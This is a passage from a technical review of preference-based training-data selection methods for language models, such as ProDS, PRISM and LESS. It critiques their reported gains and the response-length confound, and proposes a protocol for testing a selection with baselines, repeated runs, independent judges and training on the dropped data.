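| Gu and colleagues | −0.3 | +5.1 | −1.9 |

Of the three gains, only the one on TyDi QA appears every time. Gu and colleagues report the variation over three runs, and by that measure the change on BBH is about two and a half standard errors below zero. The experiments differed in that Gu and colleagues added two sources to the pool. Lin and colleagues also used the same curvature approximation for all their methods, so their version of LESS may differ from the original.

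The scores themselves vary even more. On MMLU, the same method with the same model and budget scored 50.2, 47.1 and 45.2. That five-point range is about eight times ProDS's gain over LESS on this test, so a comparison with a score copied from another paper means little.

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of ProDS or PRISM. The newest model in either method's capability tests is Qwen3.5-4B, in the private safety experiment.

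Gu and colleagues also found that the selection depends heavily on how the target prompts are worded. They wrote five versions of each target example that differed only in irrelevant wording or layout, then compared the resulting selections using the number of examples two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. With LESS, this ratio averaged 48% for Llama-2-7B, so two selections shared about 65% of their examples. For grade-school mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Base, the ratio was 13%, or about 23% of examples shared. A preference direction might be less sensitive, because both responses follow the same prompt and some of the effect of its wording should cancel, but nobody has tested this.

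### What the selection contained

Benchmark scores don't show why a selection worked, so Guo and colleagues also looked at the examples ProDS chose. They measured how far the selected instructions were from the WizardLM prompts, and had GPT-3.5 sort the Alpaca examples into WizardLM's 18 categories, such as law, sport and code debugging. The top 5% had nearly the same mix of categories as all of Alpaca.

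Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the selection stays diverse. It also means that ProDS didn't shift the selection towards any broad subject, since a random 5% would have had much the same mix. Any match to the target must lie in finer topics or in style. The average distance from a random 5% to the test prompts would help show whether there is such a match, but Guo and colleagues give distances only for ProDS and IFD.

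Guo and colleagues also print the training example that best matched each of several target pairs. Some matches are plausible, such as the one for a pair about writing a catchy introduction to a short story, which replaces "very happy" with "ecstatic". Others are harder to explain. For a target pair describing a silver chain, the best match is a prompt for a description of "Species X", with a response that makes up a nocturnal mammal with black and white fur. They write that the chosen response and the training example both prioritise factual accuracy, but there are no facts about Species X to get right.

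People can easily find a reason for a match after seeing it. A fairer test would show readers the target pair with two training examples from the same category, one ranked at the top and one chosen at random, without saying which is which. If readers can't identify the top-ranked example more than half the time, there is little reason to trust the explanations.

### The response-length check

To test whether ProDS was only matching GPT-4's preference for shorter responses, Guo and colleagues built a second subset, also 5% of Alpaca, from the longest responses, with the same mix of 18 categories. Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.056 after training on ProDS's selection and 1.028 after training on the long responses. The difference is well within the standard error of about 0.075.

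They conclude that ProDS captures other preferences besides length. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the second selection didn't use the preference scores. It kept only the first selection's mix of categories, which was close to that of the whole pool. Choosing the longest responses in each category worked about as well as ProDS, so the experiment provides no evidence that the preference scores helped. It shows that training on long responses did little harm on a test where the judge slightly favoured short ones.

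Although the totals are similar, the results differ widely between categories. In the TruthfulQA category, the model trained on ProDS's selection won 80% of its comparisons with the full-data model and lost 20%, while the model trained on long responses won 20% and lost 40%. In the writing category, the long-response model did better, winning 50% and losing 30%, while the ProDS model won 20% and lost 50%. The categories average only 12 prompts each, so much of this variation could be chance.

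The short responses in ProDS's selection may not reflect GPT-4's preferences at all. Nayak and colleagues used no preference pairs, yet they found that LESS gradients led to shorter examples than the other two similarity measures on all five of their tasks. ProDS uses the same kind of gradients for its candidates, so it could have the same tendency.

A better check would control for response length. The developer could divide the pool into narrow bands by length and take the 5% with the highest preference scores from each band, so that the selection has the same spread of lengths as the pool. If the selection still beats a random sample, something other than length is responsible.

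### A protocol for testing a selection

To find out what caused an improvement, a developer can train several models that differ in one respect at a time. The models should share the same base model and fine-tuning settings, and their training subsets should be the same size. Li and colleagues followed this rule and used the recommended default settings for each rival method. A developer who tunes one method should tune the others as much.

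Five comparison models cover the main alternative explanations.

| Comparison model | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | It scores higher than the fine-tuned models |
| Trained on a random sample, drawn again for each run | Its scores overlap with those of the selection |
| Trained on the whole pool | The random sample beats it too |
| Trained on data selected with the chosen responses alone | It does as well as the preference-based selection |
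| Trained on data selected with randomly swapped labels | It does as well as the preference-based selection |

The whole pool can be a weak baseline. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on their whole pool, its average score was 1.1 points lower than with a random 5%, mainly because its TyDi QA score was 66.3 instead of 73.2. A selection method could therefore beat the whole pool in that setting without selecting better than chance.

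The last two comparisons test the preference pairs directly. For the reference-answer version, the developer keeps the prompts, pool, warm-up and ranking rule, but replaces g_chosen − g_rejected with g_chosen. For the swapped-label version, the developer exchanges the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs. The prompts and responses stay the same, but the pairs no longer show which response is better. With only a few dozen pairs, one random swap may still leave a useful direction by chance, so the developer should try several.

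#### Runs and checkpoints

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest gain the developer cares about. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as is typical of Xia and colleagues' results for LESS. Detecting a true gain of 0.6 points with 80% probability then takes about 17 runs of each method, while detecting a gain of 1.6 points takes about four. Three runs are therefore enough to detect PRISM's larger gains on TyDi QA, but not a gain as small as ProDS's on MMLU.

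Each run should repeat the whole procedure, including the random warm-up sample and the selection, because repeating only the final training doesn't show how much the selected examples vary between runs. A few runs should also use reworded target prompts. If the gain changes sign with the wording, the method is selecting examples that match the wording rather than the task.

The developer should fix the size of the selection and the point at which training stops in advance, or choose them on separate validation data. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) uses validation data to choose the best checkpoint and reports its test score next to that of the final checkpoint. A gain that appears at only one of these checkpoints is unreliable.

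#### Judges and length

For open-ended tasks, the judge that labels the target pairs shouldn't also score the final models. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* uses the same five test sets and winning score as ProDS but GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, so rescoring ProDS's models with that judge would be simple. Both judges come from OpenAI and may share some preferences, so a judge from another developer would be a stronger test. If the lead shrinks sharply with a new judge, the selection was probably fitted to the first judge's preferences. People can also check a sample of the comparisons without knowing which model wrote which response.

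The developer should check response length in both the selected data and the trained model's answers. Two useful extra baselines are a random sample with the same spread of response lengths as the selection and a sample of the longest responses. If either does as well as the selection, the developer can get the same result without computing gradients. If training on the selection makes the model's answers much longer or shorter, the comparison should also correct for length, as AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate does.

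#### Training on the dropped data

A useful ranking should also distinguish among the examples it rejects. The developer can train one model on the lowest-ranked examples and another on examples from the middle, each with as many examples as the selection. The model trained on the top group should do best, the one trained on the random sample should fall in between, and the one trained on the bottom group should do worst. Guo and colleagues plotted the 5% of Alpaca that ProDS ranked lowest, but they don't report training a model on it.

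If the bottom group does as well as the top one, the ranking contains little information about the task, regardless of how the selected data scored. If the middle group does best, as it did when Zhang and colleagues ranked preference pairs by influence, the developer should try dropping the examples with extreme scores.

The developer should also read some of the dropped examples and test the model on tasks outside the target set. Selecting for better essays might discard nearly all the code in a mixed pool, and comparing essays wouldn't reveal the resulting loss of programming ability.
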